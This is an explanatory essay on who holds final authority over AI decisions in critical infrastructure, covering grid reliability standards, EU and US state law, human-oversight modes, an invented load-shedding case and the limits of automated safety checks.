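# Who has the final say over AI decisions in critical infrastructure

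## What AI decides in critical infrastructure, and what final authority means

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. The organisations that run them use office systems for billing, email and planning, and operational technology (OT) to run the physical equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines OT as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage other devices which do. Examples include the controller that opens a valve at a water treatment works and the software a control room uses to open a circuit breaker remotely. A clerk can usually correct a billing error the next week, but a mistaken command to a breaker takes effect at once and may hurt people before anyone notices.

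Engineers have used statistical models and automatic control in critical infrastructure for many years. More recently, infrastructure owners have begun to add systems that learn from data, and some of these recommend or take actions that people used to be responsible for. This has led to a dispute over whether the final say about such actions should belong to software that checks the AI, the person in the control room, or a regulator or court. But "final say" covers several different powers, and some of the disagreement seems to come from confusing them.

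### Where AI sits

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* to advise infrastructure owners. It arranges the uses of AI by the Purdue Model, a widely used scheme that divides an industrial network into levels, from the sensors at the bottom to the head office at the top.

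| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | The devices supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers that regulate one process | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operators' screens | Predictive models warn of early equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and stored operating data | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
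| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents help with workflows; other models analyse exported OT data and look for threats |

Most AI models at levels 0 to 3 are predictive. They take in measurements and return a number or a category, such as the chance that a generator will fail within thirty days. Large language models, which produce text in response to a written request, are mostly used at levels 4 and 5. Where safety is concerned, CISA and its partners want them to stay at those levels, because language models sometimes fabricate plausible answers and so "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

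The table lists the agencies' examples of established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how many utilities let a model act unaided. It does show that a model's sophistication is a poor guide to how much it controls. A tiny level 1 model may adjust equipment directly, while a language model in the head office, reading data sent out from the OT network, can't control anything physical. Vendors increasingly build AI into their devices, including models that predict grid frequency, so a utility could acquire it without choosing to, simply by replacing old equipment. In their guidance, which is entirely voluntary, CISA and the other agencies therefore advise owners to use their contracts to demand details of embedded AI and to specify when the operator can switch it off.

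In grid control rooms, AI usually seems to make recommendations. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning gives its operators real-time insights and recommendations that let them make faster and better-informed decisions. By this account, the operator still makes the decision, at least formally.

### Three powers

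When an electricity company has to disconnect some of its customers, a person or a piece of software has the power to decide which ones and start the switching. Someone else may be able to refuse, halt or reverse that decision, which engineers call an override. Afterwards, someone may determine whether the decision was right and what follows if it was wrong.

These powers operate on different timescales. Software can choose in seconds. Once the breakers open, it is too late to prevent the outage, but an operator can still shorten it by closing them again. A ruling may come a year later, from people who have the records and know things that nobody in the control room could have known. They can't undo the outage, but they can order compensation, change the rule for the next shortage, or clear the people involved.

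Final authority is the power to make a decision, or a ruling on a decision, that no one else in the process can set aside. A person can have it over one of these matters and lack it over the others. An operator whose refusal no one can overrule has final authority over whether the breakers open, but a regulator may still rule against her later. The common demand for "a human in the loop" therefore only partly settles who has the final say, because it requires that someone be able to intervene but leaves open who judges the result. Similarly, people who want a court to have the last word want it to rule on decisions after they are made.

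### Who holds them in an electricity network today

North America has unusually explicit rules on this. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards divide the work among several kinds of organisation. A Reliability Coordinator oversees a wide area, a Balancing Authority matches generation to demand, and a Transmission Operator runs the high-voltage network in its territory. Generator Operators run power plants, and Distribution Providers deliver electricity to customers. The terms are easy to confuse, because a "Transmission Operator" is an organisation, while the person at the desk is a "System Operator".

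NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires each Transmission Operator and Balancing Authority to act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by issuing Operating Instructions to others. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (IRO-001-4, 2017) places the same duty on the Reliability Coordinator. These organisations are therefore obliged to use their authority, and one that stands by while its area becomes unstable breaks the standard.

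The organisation that receives an instruction may refuse only if it physically cannot comply, or if complying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. It must then tell the issuer that it cannot comply, and it must be able to produce a copy of the requirement it relied on. It may not refuse because it thinks the instruction is unwise. FERC had pressed for this strictness. In a passage that NERC quotes in its rationale, the commission held that such directives should be binding at all times, not just during emergencies. FERC's *Order No. 817* (2015) approved the revised standards, and NERC has revised the transmission standard several times since.

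NERC or one of its regional bodies monitors and enforces compliance afterwards, using evidence such as operator logs and voice recordings. In Québec, the provincial energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, does the monitoring. These bodies judge whether an organisation met the standard. Neither standard covers whether a particular household or clinic should have lost power, so a customer with that complaint has to take it elsewhere.

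NERC's glossary reserves the term "Operating Instruction" for a command by operating personnel, so an AI's recommendation is not one until a person issues it. But the standard also lets a Transmission Operator act through "its own actions", which on its face does not require a person to do the switching. A company could presumably let software do it and remain answerable for the result. NERC requires companies to give their System Operators authority to approve planned outages of monitoring and control equipment. The standard's other powers and duties belong to the organisation, and how many of them pass to control room staff depends on the employer.

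### Three positions on the final say

People who would change these arrangements as AI takes on more of the work, or defend them against it, tend towards one of three positions:

- Well-built automated checks are enough, because a decision that has passed the right tests deserves trust without anyone judging it again.
- A person must have the last word, because only someone who understands the situation can notice that the machine has misread it.
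- Accountable institutions must have the last word, because the people who bear the harm need a judge who answers to the public and did not take part in the decision.

CISA and its partners come close to arguing that a person should have the final say. They write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of people and property around the equipment, and they advise owners to limit AI's active control of infrastructure without a human in the loop. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, leans towards institutions, though he also wants humans to stay in the loop. In *When We Let Machines Decide What's True* (United Nations University, 2026), he observes that societies built courts, regulators, laboratories and standards bodies to verify knowledge, and that AI now does a growing share of the verifying. He asks whether the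 developer, manufacturer, operator, regulator, certification authority or data owner is accountable when an AI measurement system makes a serious error. In his view, existing law has partial answers at best. His essay, drawn from a conference speech about weighing and measurement, offers an argument rather than evidence that institutions judge machines well.

These positions typically overlap. Someone can want good automated checks, an operator who can stop the system, and a regulator overseeing both, since each applies at a different time. The positions conflict only when the outcomes differ, as when every automated check passes but the operator still refuses, or when the operator approves and a regulator later finds that she should not have.

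### What European law counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, partly addresses who has the final say. The Act puts its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the fields in which a system can qualify as high-risk, and point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

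Much depends on what counts as a "safety component". The 2024 text defines it as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, narrows this for infrastructure to systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are a water-pressure monitor and a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. A model that forecasts demand so that a utility can buy power cheaply would probably fall outside. Under a broader reading in a law-firm note published in May (Mondaq, 2026), Annex III covers most operational AI in energy management and critical infrastructure. That reading seems too broad given the recital, but the boundary will stay uncertain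 until authorities apply it to real systems.

Where the high-risk class does apply, the duties include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight (under Article 14), conformity assessment and registration. Critical infrastructure systems are registered at national level, not in the EU database used for most other high-risk systems. The duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the Act, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start of the Annex III duties, including those for critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Mondaq's note, the start was delayed because the technical standards and guidance that companies needed to comply were not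 ready. The political agreement reached in May did not change the duties themselves.

In the United States, NIST is writing a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, announced in April 2026. The profile will be voluntary, like CISA's guidance. According to the same law-firm note, it will probably become more binding in practice, because insurers and business partners write NIST's guidance into policies and contracts, and plaintiffs cite it as evidence of what reasonable care required.

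### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented, but the job it describes is real. When generation runs short, grid organisations order load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting customers to keep the whole system from collapsing. Winter Storm Uri in 2021 led to the largest controlled shedding of firm load (supply that customers normally count on) in US history, according to Texas RE's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance*. Many utilities already use software to shed load. *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability*, from the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), one of NERC's regional bodies, describes programs that display the megawatts on each circuit, ask the operator to confirm each control action and rotate the outage among circuits. Utilities try to spare critical loads, and MRO's *When manual load shedding is necessary* gives hospitals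 as an example.

Utilities largely decide who counts as critical. According to the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Critical Natural Gas Guidance*, utilities must prioritise critical natural gas facilities, but each has discretion in ranking them against other critical loads, and the commission expects each to develop its own classifications.

Now the invented utility. It has 400 feeders, the local lines that carry power from substations to neighbourhoods, and each feeder carries 2.5 megawatts (MW), which makes 1,000 MW in all. One evening generation falls short, and the Balancing Authority instructs the utility to shed 100 MW within 10 minutes. The arithmetic is simple:

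100 MW ÷ 2.5 MW per feeder = 40 feeders

Suppose a utility must cut power to 40 of its 400 feeders. Its AI chooses which ones, excluding any that supply a site on the utility's register of protected sites. The operator can stop the selection before the breakers open. But the register is out of date and omits a dialysis clinic on one of the chosen feeders. The clinic loses power to its dialysis machines and afterwards objects.

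The instruction fixed an amount and a deadline, and the utility had almost no room to refuse it. The utility was free to choose the neighbourhoods, and it had handed that choice to the AI. There are about 2 × 10^55 ways to pick 40 feeders out of 400, so it makes more sense for a reviewer to ask whether the selection met the utility's conditions than whether it was the best one possible. The utility can reasonably answer that it shed the right amount in time and that the AI spared every site on the register. The clinic can accept that and still complain, because the utility was responsible for keeping the register accurate.

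European law would not clearly settle how to classify this AI. A bad selection endangers people, which fits the Act's definition of a safety component. But a utility arguably can't function in a shortage without some way of selecting feeders, and the recital suggests that components a system needs to function are not safety components.

The clinic's objection also affects people who don't know about it. If the register had been correct, the AI would have left the clinic's feeder on and would have had to cut off a different neighbourhood to reach 100 MW.

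## Sorting decisions by speed, reversibility and harm

The utility in the invented case let its AI choose the feeders and let the operator stop the selection. It could instead have required her approval before any breaker opened, or not let the AI choose at all. No single arrangement suits everything a utility does, because some of its decisions take milliseconds and others take months. A utility can sort most of its decisions by asking four questions: how much time there is, whether anyone can undo the action, how large and widespread the harm could be, and whether the choice favours one group of people at another's expense.

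### Time

The time test compares how long a person needs to review a decision properly with how long she has before it is too late to act. If the review takes longer, a rule that requires her approval in effect forbids the action.

The clearest examples of actions that must happen too fast for people to take them predate AI. A protective relay measures the current or voltage on a line and trips the breaker when it detects a fault such as a short circuit, usually within a fraction of a second. Without it, the fault could wreck equipment before anyone in the control room had read the alarm. Automatic under-frequency load shedding is another example. When demand exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Europe. If it drops too far, power plants disconnect to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse. To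 prevent this, relays at substations cut off preset blocks of customers as the frequency falls past set thresholds.

Hardly anyone wants a person to approve these actions, partly because they must happen quickly and partly because conventional relays are predictable. A relay compares a measurement with a number an engineer chose, so another engineer can work out beforehand what it will do. A model that has learned from data is usually much harder to predict. The need for speed is therefore a good argument for automating these actions, but a weaker one for using AI to do it.

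Under-frequency shedding also disconnects people, so it is a useful comparison with the invented case. The relay controls only when the power is cut. Engineers chose who would lose power, perhaps years earlier, when they decided which feeders to include in the scheme. The invented utility's AI chooses who loses power on the evening itself, but it has 10 minutes to do so, so there is no physical reason for it to act without approval.

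### Reversibility

An action is reversible in practice only if someone will notice the mistake and correct it before the harm becomes permanent. An operator can end an outage by closing the breaker again, but she has to find out about the harm first. This is rarely a problem for a flat that loses power for twenty minutes. A patient who depends on powered equipment may have much less time, and the operator may not know that the patient exists.

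During a shortage, reconnecting one feeder also means cutting off another, so the operator can move the outage but can't cancel it.

### Size and spread of harm

Harm can be large because it is severe for one person, reaches many people, or spreads from one system to another. Spreading harm is a particular worry in infrastructure. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on robots and other physical AI systems, describes electricity and communications networks as hubs through which a small failure can escalate, because so many other services depend on them.

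A July 2025 draft of California's SB 833, discussed below, would have required reports of "adverse events" to which an AI system had contributed. These included any death, any serious injury needing treatment, a significant disruption lasting more than an hour, a compromise of sensitive data affecting more than 100 people, and a loss above $50,000 to any one person or organisation. The drafters meant these thresholds for reporting and later removed them, but a utility could use similar ones to decide in advance which actions need approval.

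It would also have to consider actions together. If the invented utility sheds 40 feeders in each of ten shortages, it can black out each of its 400 feeders once or the same 40 ten times. Each decision looks equally harmful on its own, so a reviewer would see the difference only by looking at all ten.

### Whose interests the choice serves

Some decisions rest on facts that an engineer can check, such as whether a line is overloaded. Engineers can't settle by measurement whether a dialysis clinic should rank above a gas facility that supplies power stations, because that depends on whose interests come first. In Texas, as described earlier, the regulator leaves much of this ranking to the utilities.

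This test differs from the others in showing that people should choose the ranking and answer for it, not that a person must make every selection. A machine can apply a ranking faster and more consistently than a person can. If nobody chooses the ranking, the AI will still rank people, based on whatever its developers told it to optimise and whatever its data contained.

A machine can reasonably act alone when the action is too fast for review, or when a mistake would be small and easy to correct. A person should approve the action beforehand when there is time and the harm would be serious or hard to undo. Only people should set the rules for dividing a loss among people. The hard cases are those where the action is too urgent for review but a mistake could do grave harm. The solution is usually for people to decide in advance, as engineers did with under-frequency shedding.

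### Four oversight modes

Sharma and Pursiainen, who work at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, arrange the possibilities into four modes of oversight:

- **Human out of the loop.** The system acts without routine human involvement, within predefined safety limits and with something to fall back on. They propose this for routine operation and for stabilising the grid in milliseconds.
- **Human on the loop.** The system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it or take over. They propose this for predictive maintenance and steady operation.
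- **Human in the loop.** The system can't proceed until a person approves. They propose this for restoring service, reconfiguring a network and other decisions with serious consequences.
- **Human in command.** People set the goals, limits and thresholds for escalation, and the system works within them. They propose this for crises and disaster recovery, where someone has to answer politically, legally and ethically for the trade-offs.

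If a supervisor does nothing, the AI's action goes ahead when the supervisor is on the loop, but not when the supervisor is in the loop.

They then match the modes to sectors:

| Sector | Systems considered | Oversight proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Drones and robots that inspect pylons, pipelines, wind farms and subsea equipment | On or in the loop; in command in large outages |
| Transport | Autonomous vehicles, drones and ships | On the loop in routine supervision; in the loop or in command in emergencies |
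| Water, wastewater and digital infrastructure | Robots that inspect pipes, tunnels, dams and undersea cables | On the loop for inspection; in the loop where an intervention affects safety or service |
| Health | Delivery robots, monitoring systems and robot-assisted surgery | In the loop by default; in command for strategic and ethically sensitive decisions |
| Food and agriculture | Robots that spray, weed, plant and harvest | On the loop in routine work; in the loop where failure affects safety, the environment or supply |
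| Space and other harsh environments | Orbital, planetary and subsea robots | Out of the loop or on it in routine work; in command for mission choices |

The general idea has reasonable support. Sharma and Pursiainen interpret the EU's AI Act as requiring human oversight of high-risk systems while still permitting fully automated operation. They also rely on two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), one on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that don't use AI, and one on whether people can observe a system, take control from it and verify that they can. From these they infer that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

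The sector table, by contrast, rests on arguments from existing literature, and the paper includes no trials, incident data or comparisons between modes to support it. Keeping a person in the loop for hospital robots may be sensible, but nothing in the paper shows that patients do better that way than with a supervisor on the loop. The energy row also covers inspection robots, so it is of little use for judging software that selects feeders.

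I suspect a sector is simply too large a unit.

The paper's examples from the power grid fall under all four modes: balancing load in milliseconds, predicting equipment faults, restoring service and managing a large outage. The paper accepts that a system may need to switch between modes or run several at once. This suggests sorting by action and using the sector as a rough guide at most.

Sorting the invented AI's decisions still takes a lot of judgement. Its choice of feeders reconfigures the network with serious consequences, which is a reason to require approval beforehand. The choice is made in a crisis, which is a reason to keep people in command. It also helps prevent a cascading failure, which Sharma and Pursiainen give as a reason for full automation, but only where people are physically too slow to act.

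Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a simpler scheme for AI in general. They put a person on the loop for low-risk systems, in the loop for medium- and high-risk systems, and in command where people must keep ultimate authority. They acknowledge that review can delay urgent decisions but offer no mode for actions too fast for anyone to review. A utility that sorted decisions by risk alone would require human approval before clearing a dangerous fault, and the delay would let the equipment burn.

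Writers also use the labels differently. For Sharma and Pursiainen, a human in command sets policy from above. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate the same term with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions about safety in a clinical trial, which Sharma and Pursiainen would presumably call being in the loop. A contract or law that requires only a "human in command" could therefore mean either arrangement, so it is safer to state who must do what, and by when.

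### What fits into ten minutes

Suppose the utility in this invented case requires a person to approve the choice of feeders. It can arrange this in several ways, and the times below are also invented.

| What the operator approves | Time needed in the emergency | Within the 10-minute limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 40 feeders, at 30 seconds each | 40 × 30 seconds = 20 minutes | No |
| One plan covering all 40 | 3 minutes | Yes, with 7 minutes left |
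| Nothing, because managers approved the priority rules beforehand | 0 minutes | Yes |

An operator who reviews the feeders one by one will have approved 20 of them when the time limit expires, for a total of 50 MW, half of what the Balancing Authority ordered. With a second operator, the full review would take exactly 10 minutes, leaving no time for switching. Some existing load-shedding programs, as noted earlier, have the operator confirm each control action. At five seconds a click, one operator would finish in 3 minutes 20 seconds, but she would be confirming the actions without really reviewing them.

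Approving a single plan takes about as long, and she can use the time better. Three minutes across 40 feeders is 4.5 seconds each, so she can't study them individually, but she can check that the total is right, that no hospital is on the list and that the outage doesn't fall entirely on one district. If she rejects the plan and spends another 3 minutes on a second one, she still has 4 minutes for the switching. She almost certainly won't find the dialysis clinic, because the plan relies on the same outdated register as the AI.

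Approving the rules in advance takes no time on the evening itself, and it gives people weeks to decide which sites to protect, how to rotate outages, and how often somebody must telephone the clinics to confirm that the register is correct. Of the three arrangements, only this one has a realistic chance of catching the error. However, the rules may not fit the actual emergency. The utility can reduce this risk by combining the two arrangements that meet the limit, so that managers approve the rules and the operator then approves the plan.

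### California's attempt to require approval

California came fairly close to requiring approval by law. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025 as only a statement of intent, then amended it in March to impose a duty. CalMatters' bill-tracking page, *SB 833* (2025), reproduces the successive versions.

The bill applied to state agencies responsible for operating, managing, overseeing or controlling access to critical infrastructure. It called these agencies "operators", though the word usually means people in a control room. In *SB 833* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed the agencies active in each sector and the AI that they or the companies they regulate were using. The transport department had traffic signals that adapt to live conditions, the fire department had software that spots wildfires, and the highway patrol had cameras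 that scan number plates. For energy, the committee named the Public Utilities Commission and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the state's high-voltage grid and was preparing to use AI in managing outages. It is unclear whether the bill would have covered CAISO, because it is a nonprofit corporation.

SB 833 would not have covered privately owned utilities, including those that serve most Californians, so they could have let an AI choose feeders without meeting the bill's requirements. A Senate analysis of the bill discussed an AI tool for searching documents at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, but the plant's owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, is a private company.

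A covered agency had to make sure that a human monitored the AI in real time, and that a human reviewed and approved "any plan or action" before the system carried it out. Taken literally, this would have required someone to approve each change of an adaptive traffic signal, so the exceptions mattered a great deal. There were two, in successive versions:

- The March 2025 version exempted an existing automated system from both monitoring and approval if the system was critical to state infrastructure and human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised it.
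- The July 2025 version covered new systems as well, but lifted only the approval rule. If the agency's oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive" to the AI system's operation, the agency had to review the system's actions periodically instead.

The July exception was better in one respect, because monitoring continued. But it depended on disruption to the AI system, not on how severe the harm was or whether anyone could reverse it. An agency could have used it for a grave decision just because approval was inconvenient. The bill set no interval for the periodic reviews. The staff who granted the exception also carried out the agency's annual assessment of its own compliance and sent a summary to the state's Department of Technology.

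There was some reason to worry about leaving this to the agencies. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Department of Technology had surveyed 204 state bodies about "high-risk" automated decision systems. All 198 that replied said they had none, which the committee found hard to reconcile with agencies' wide use of AI.

The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 3 June 2025, according to its official history. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office gave the vote as 36–0 in *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, and said the bill would be the first such law in the country. In July the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 15–0, after McNerney agreed to remove the reporting of adverse events. Technology and business groups opposed the bill, but the committee thought this change had met their main concern. They seem to have objected mostly to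 the reports, and much less to human approval.

Then came the costs. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations, in *SB 833* (2025), collected these estimates in August:

| Agency | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Technology (three posts) | $1.8 million | $1.5 million |
| Office of Emergency Services (six posts) | about $4.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Department of Forestry and Fire Protection | no estimate; possibly hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars | no estimate |

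The committee thought the cost across all agencies might reach tens of millions of dollars a year. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of approval alone, because the emergency office's estimate included training, software and security monitoring. The fire department said it already had people overseeing its AI tools but couldn't say what that cost.

On 20 August 2025 the committee moved the bill to its suspense file, where it sets aside bills that would cost the state significant money. It postponed a hearing planned for 29 August. On 13 August 2026 it held the bill in committee, so the full Assembly never voted on SB 833. By then, the bill's 1 July 2026 deadline for agencies to comply had already passed. The official history doesn't include a reason for holding the bill. Cost is the most likely reason, given what the committee does, but that is a guess.

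### Montana's risk policies

Montana's "right to compute" act of 2025, which is in force, instead limits how far government may restrict the private use of computing. Any restriction that infringes people's rights to property and expression must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act also imposes one duty concerning infrastructure.

That duty was originally much stronger. As first introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required anyone using AI to control a critical facility to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. They also had to test a plan each year for running the facility without the AI. Legislators removed both requirements, a change that MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes as softening the rules.

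The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the company or other body using the AI to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. It must do so "after deploying the system", but the section sets no deadline. A plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies this requirement.

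Montana's rule covers private companies, unlike California's bill, but requires far less of them. It doesn't require anyone to approve a decision or to be able to stop one. Its scope is also uncertain, because it applies only to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) doesn't define the term. The Act excludes AI that performs a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to such a decision. A utility might argue that this exclusion covers an AI that only drafts a feeder plan for the operator, although the argument would be weak if the operator approved every plan without reading it.

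Some supporters still describe the stronger version. The Mackinac Center, which campaigns for such laws, says in *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) that Montana's law includes a mandatory shutdown mechanism and annual reviews, but the act as passed contains neither.

Other states have considered similar bills, with little success so far:

- In New Hampshire, the text published by the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance, in *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026), lists risk policies for AI-controlled infrastructure among the compelling interests that justify regulation. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that the bill did not become law.
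- The Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* would require risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure. It was still in a House committee in March 2026.
- South Carolina legislators introduced a bill in January 2026 that appears to follow Montana's, according to the Mackinac Center.
- Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US* reported that South Dakota was considering a bill and that one in Idaho had failed to get beyond committee.

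These bills may resemble each other because they share a template. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state lawmakers to adopt, has a *Right to Compute Act* that contains the same clause treating infrastructure as a compelling interest.

A risk policy could sort decisions effectively if it included tests like the four above and specified who approves what. Montana's law allows this but would also allow a vague policy.

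### Better design or later intervention

Michael Santoro, who teaches business ethics at Santa Clara University, disputes the assumption in SB 833 and Montana's original bill that it helps to have a person who can step in. In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, he argues that late intervention is least reliable in a crisis, when people most want it, because the person has little time, acts inconsistently, and often has the same biases and gaps in information that the system was supposed to overcome. He would put the effort into design, by examining the data, settling the trade-offs and testing the system under realistic conditions before anyone switches it on.

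One of Santoro's examples is software that sends police to places it predicts are risky, and disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods. If dispatchers override it case by case, they treat the symptom and may cause new problems elsewhere. In another example, people searching for a suspicious van rely on how and where it is driven. He argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, developers can build them into the model, which will then apply them consistently.

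His essay is an opinion piece without test data, and a later section covers the evidence on how well people supervise machines. But the invented case partly supports his argument. The operator could stop the selection but had no way of knowing that she should. A better-maintained register would have protected the clinic, while a more vigilant operator probably would not have. An operator who spares one feeder on a hunch also blacks out a different neighbourhood, which is the kind of side effect he warns about.

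A person still makes the decision when it is moved into the design, but it can be harder to see who that person is. Somebody decides that hospitals outrank clinics, or that the utility will update its register once a year, and such choices can end up in a settings file that no one outside the project has read. If the operator is the only visible human, she is likely to take the blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning from medical research about this "moral crumple zone", in which the people nearest to a system become scapegoats for failures they couldn't have understood.

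Santoro largely accepts the reply. He calls these design choices policy decisions that need democratic accountability, and he wants accountability to follow the chain of design decisions as well as the chain of command. California has partly done this for civil lawsuits. Since January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Courts can therefore still hold these defendants liable, but the rule doesn't identify which of them made the design choice. To show that, the utility would need to record who approved each priority rule, when, and on what information.

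The remaining disagreement is about surprises. Santoro's van example works because the cues are known in advance. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that infrastructure crises often involve events that nobody modelled, and that AI may then fail to act or behave erratically. They think people keep an advantage in interpreting unfamiliar situations, though not a reliable one, since stress and overload damage human judgement too. Suppose that, on the invented evening, a fire drives two hundred people into a school that no reasonable design would have put on the register, and the fire service telephones the control room. The operator now knows about the school and the AI doesn't, and she has several minutes before the deadline to ask for another plan.

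## What automated checks can and cannot establish

Someone phoned the operator, so she can ask for a plan that spares the school. Usually nobody phones, and the AI's selection is checked only by the tests that the utility set up beforehand. Software can run many of these tests without a person judging the case. Passing a test means something different for each kind of automated check.

### Limits, fallbacks and proofs

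A limit check blocks any action outside fixed physical or legal bounds. The invented utility's software might refuse a plan that sheds less than 100 MW, includes a feeder on the register of protected sites, or cuts off a feeder that has already been out for two hours. This takes a few lines of ordinary code, which an engineer can read in full, unlike the AI. A pass establishes that the numbers the check received fall inside the bounds. That protects people only if the numbers match the real network and the bounds are right. In the invented example, the plan passes because it sheds exactly 100 MW and spares every site on the register.

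Blocking a bad plan doesn't produce a better one, which is a problem when action is needed within minutes. Engineers therefore sometimes pair a complex controller with a simple one whose behaviour they have already proved. They first work out the set of conditions from which the simple controller can always bring the equipment back to safety. A monitor then checks the complex controller's next move and hands control to the simple controller if that move could take the equipment outside the set. The safety argument holds however opaque the complex controller is, but only if the sensors are accurate, the model of the equipment is correct and the switch acts fast enough.

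It also depends on having a safe state to fall back on. Railways can stop the trains. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) notes that two separately written programs controlled the signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden, and that the signals turned red whenever the programs disagreed. A grid in a shortage has no equivalent safe state, because leaving every breaker closed risks a collapse that would black out the clinic along with everyone else. The utility could still prepare a fallback, such as a rotation list that managers approved in the spring, and have software switch to it whenever the AI's plan failed a limit check. But if the managers drew up their list from the same register, the clinic's feeder could well be on it.

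Formal proof, unlike other checks, covers every possible input. An engineer states a property mathematically, such as "the program never outputs a feeder marked as protected", and then shows by logic, usually with the help of software, that the code can't violate it. A utility with 2 × 10^55 possible plans could never test them all. Such proofs are laborious but well established for ordinary code, and much harder for large learned models, so the engineer would probably prove the property for a small filter between the AI and the breakers. The filter would always block feeders marked as protected, but it could still let through the clinic's feeder, which would not be marked.

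### Counting failures

When nobody can prove that a system works, testers can still run it many times and count the mistakes. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue that regulators should give this kind of evidence more weight. They point out that explanations of opaque AI are often unreliable, and that a bad explanation can lead people to trust wrong advice. Validation, by which they mean establishing that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, doesn't require anyone to follow the system's reasoning. They would require validation before and after a system goes into use.

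This is a good argument for a diagnostic tool that handles thousands of patients a month. Shortages are much rarer, and the amount of testing becomes a problem. Suppose a wrong selection gets through with probability p, and that each selection is independent of the others. The probability of n selections in a row without an error is then (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, the utility needs a clean run so long that a system with error rate p would achieve it only 5% of the time:

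(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, when p is small

By the statistical rule of three, the utility can claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 error-free selections. To claim a rate below 1 in 20,000, it needs about 60,000 error-free selections. At 40 selections per shortage, that means 1,500 shortages, which would take 150 years even at ten shortages a year, a very poor record for a utility.

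A system with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 20,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 60,000 selections without a mistake. To have an even chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 87,000. After a single mistake, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the utility would need about 95,000 selections to make the same claim.

A computer could probably simulate 1,500 shortages in an afternoon, but the simulator needs a list of the feeders that the AI should have spared. If the utility uses the register as that list, the simulator will count every selection that blacks out the clinic as correct. Real shortages have a milder version of this problem, because the utility may learn of a mistake only when somebody complains. The 40 selections on one evening are also not truly independent, since they all come from the same copy of the register, so the figure of 60,000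 is, if anything, too low.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, reaches a harsher conclusion, that statistical methods can't feasibly establish that software meets the extremely low failure rates required when lives depend on it. A common target in aviation is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. The invented utility's target for selecting feeders is far less strict, but the utility still can't show that the target is met by waiting for shortages.

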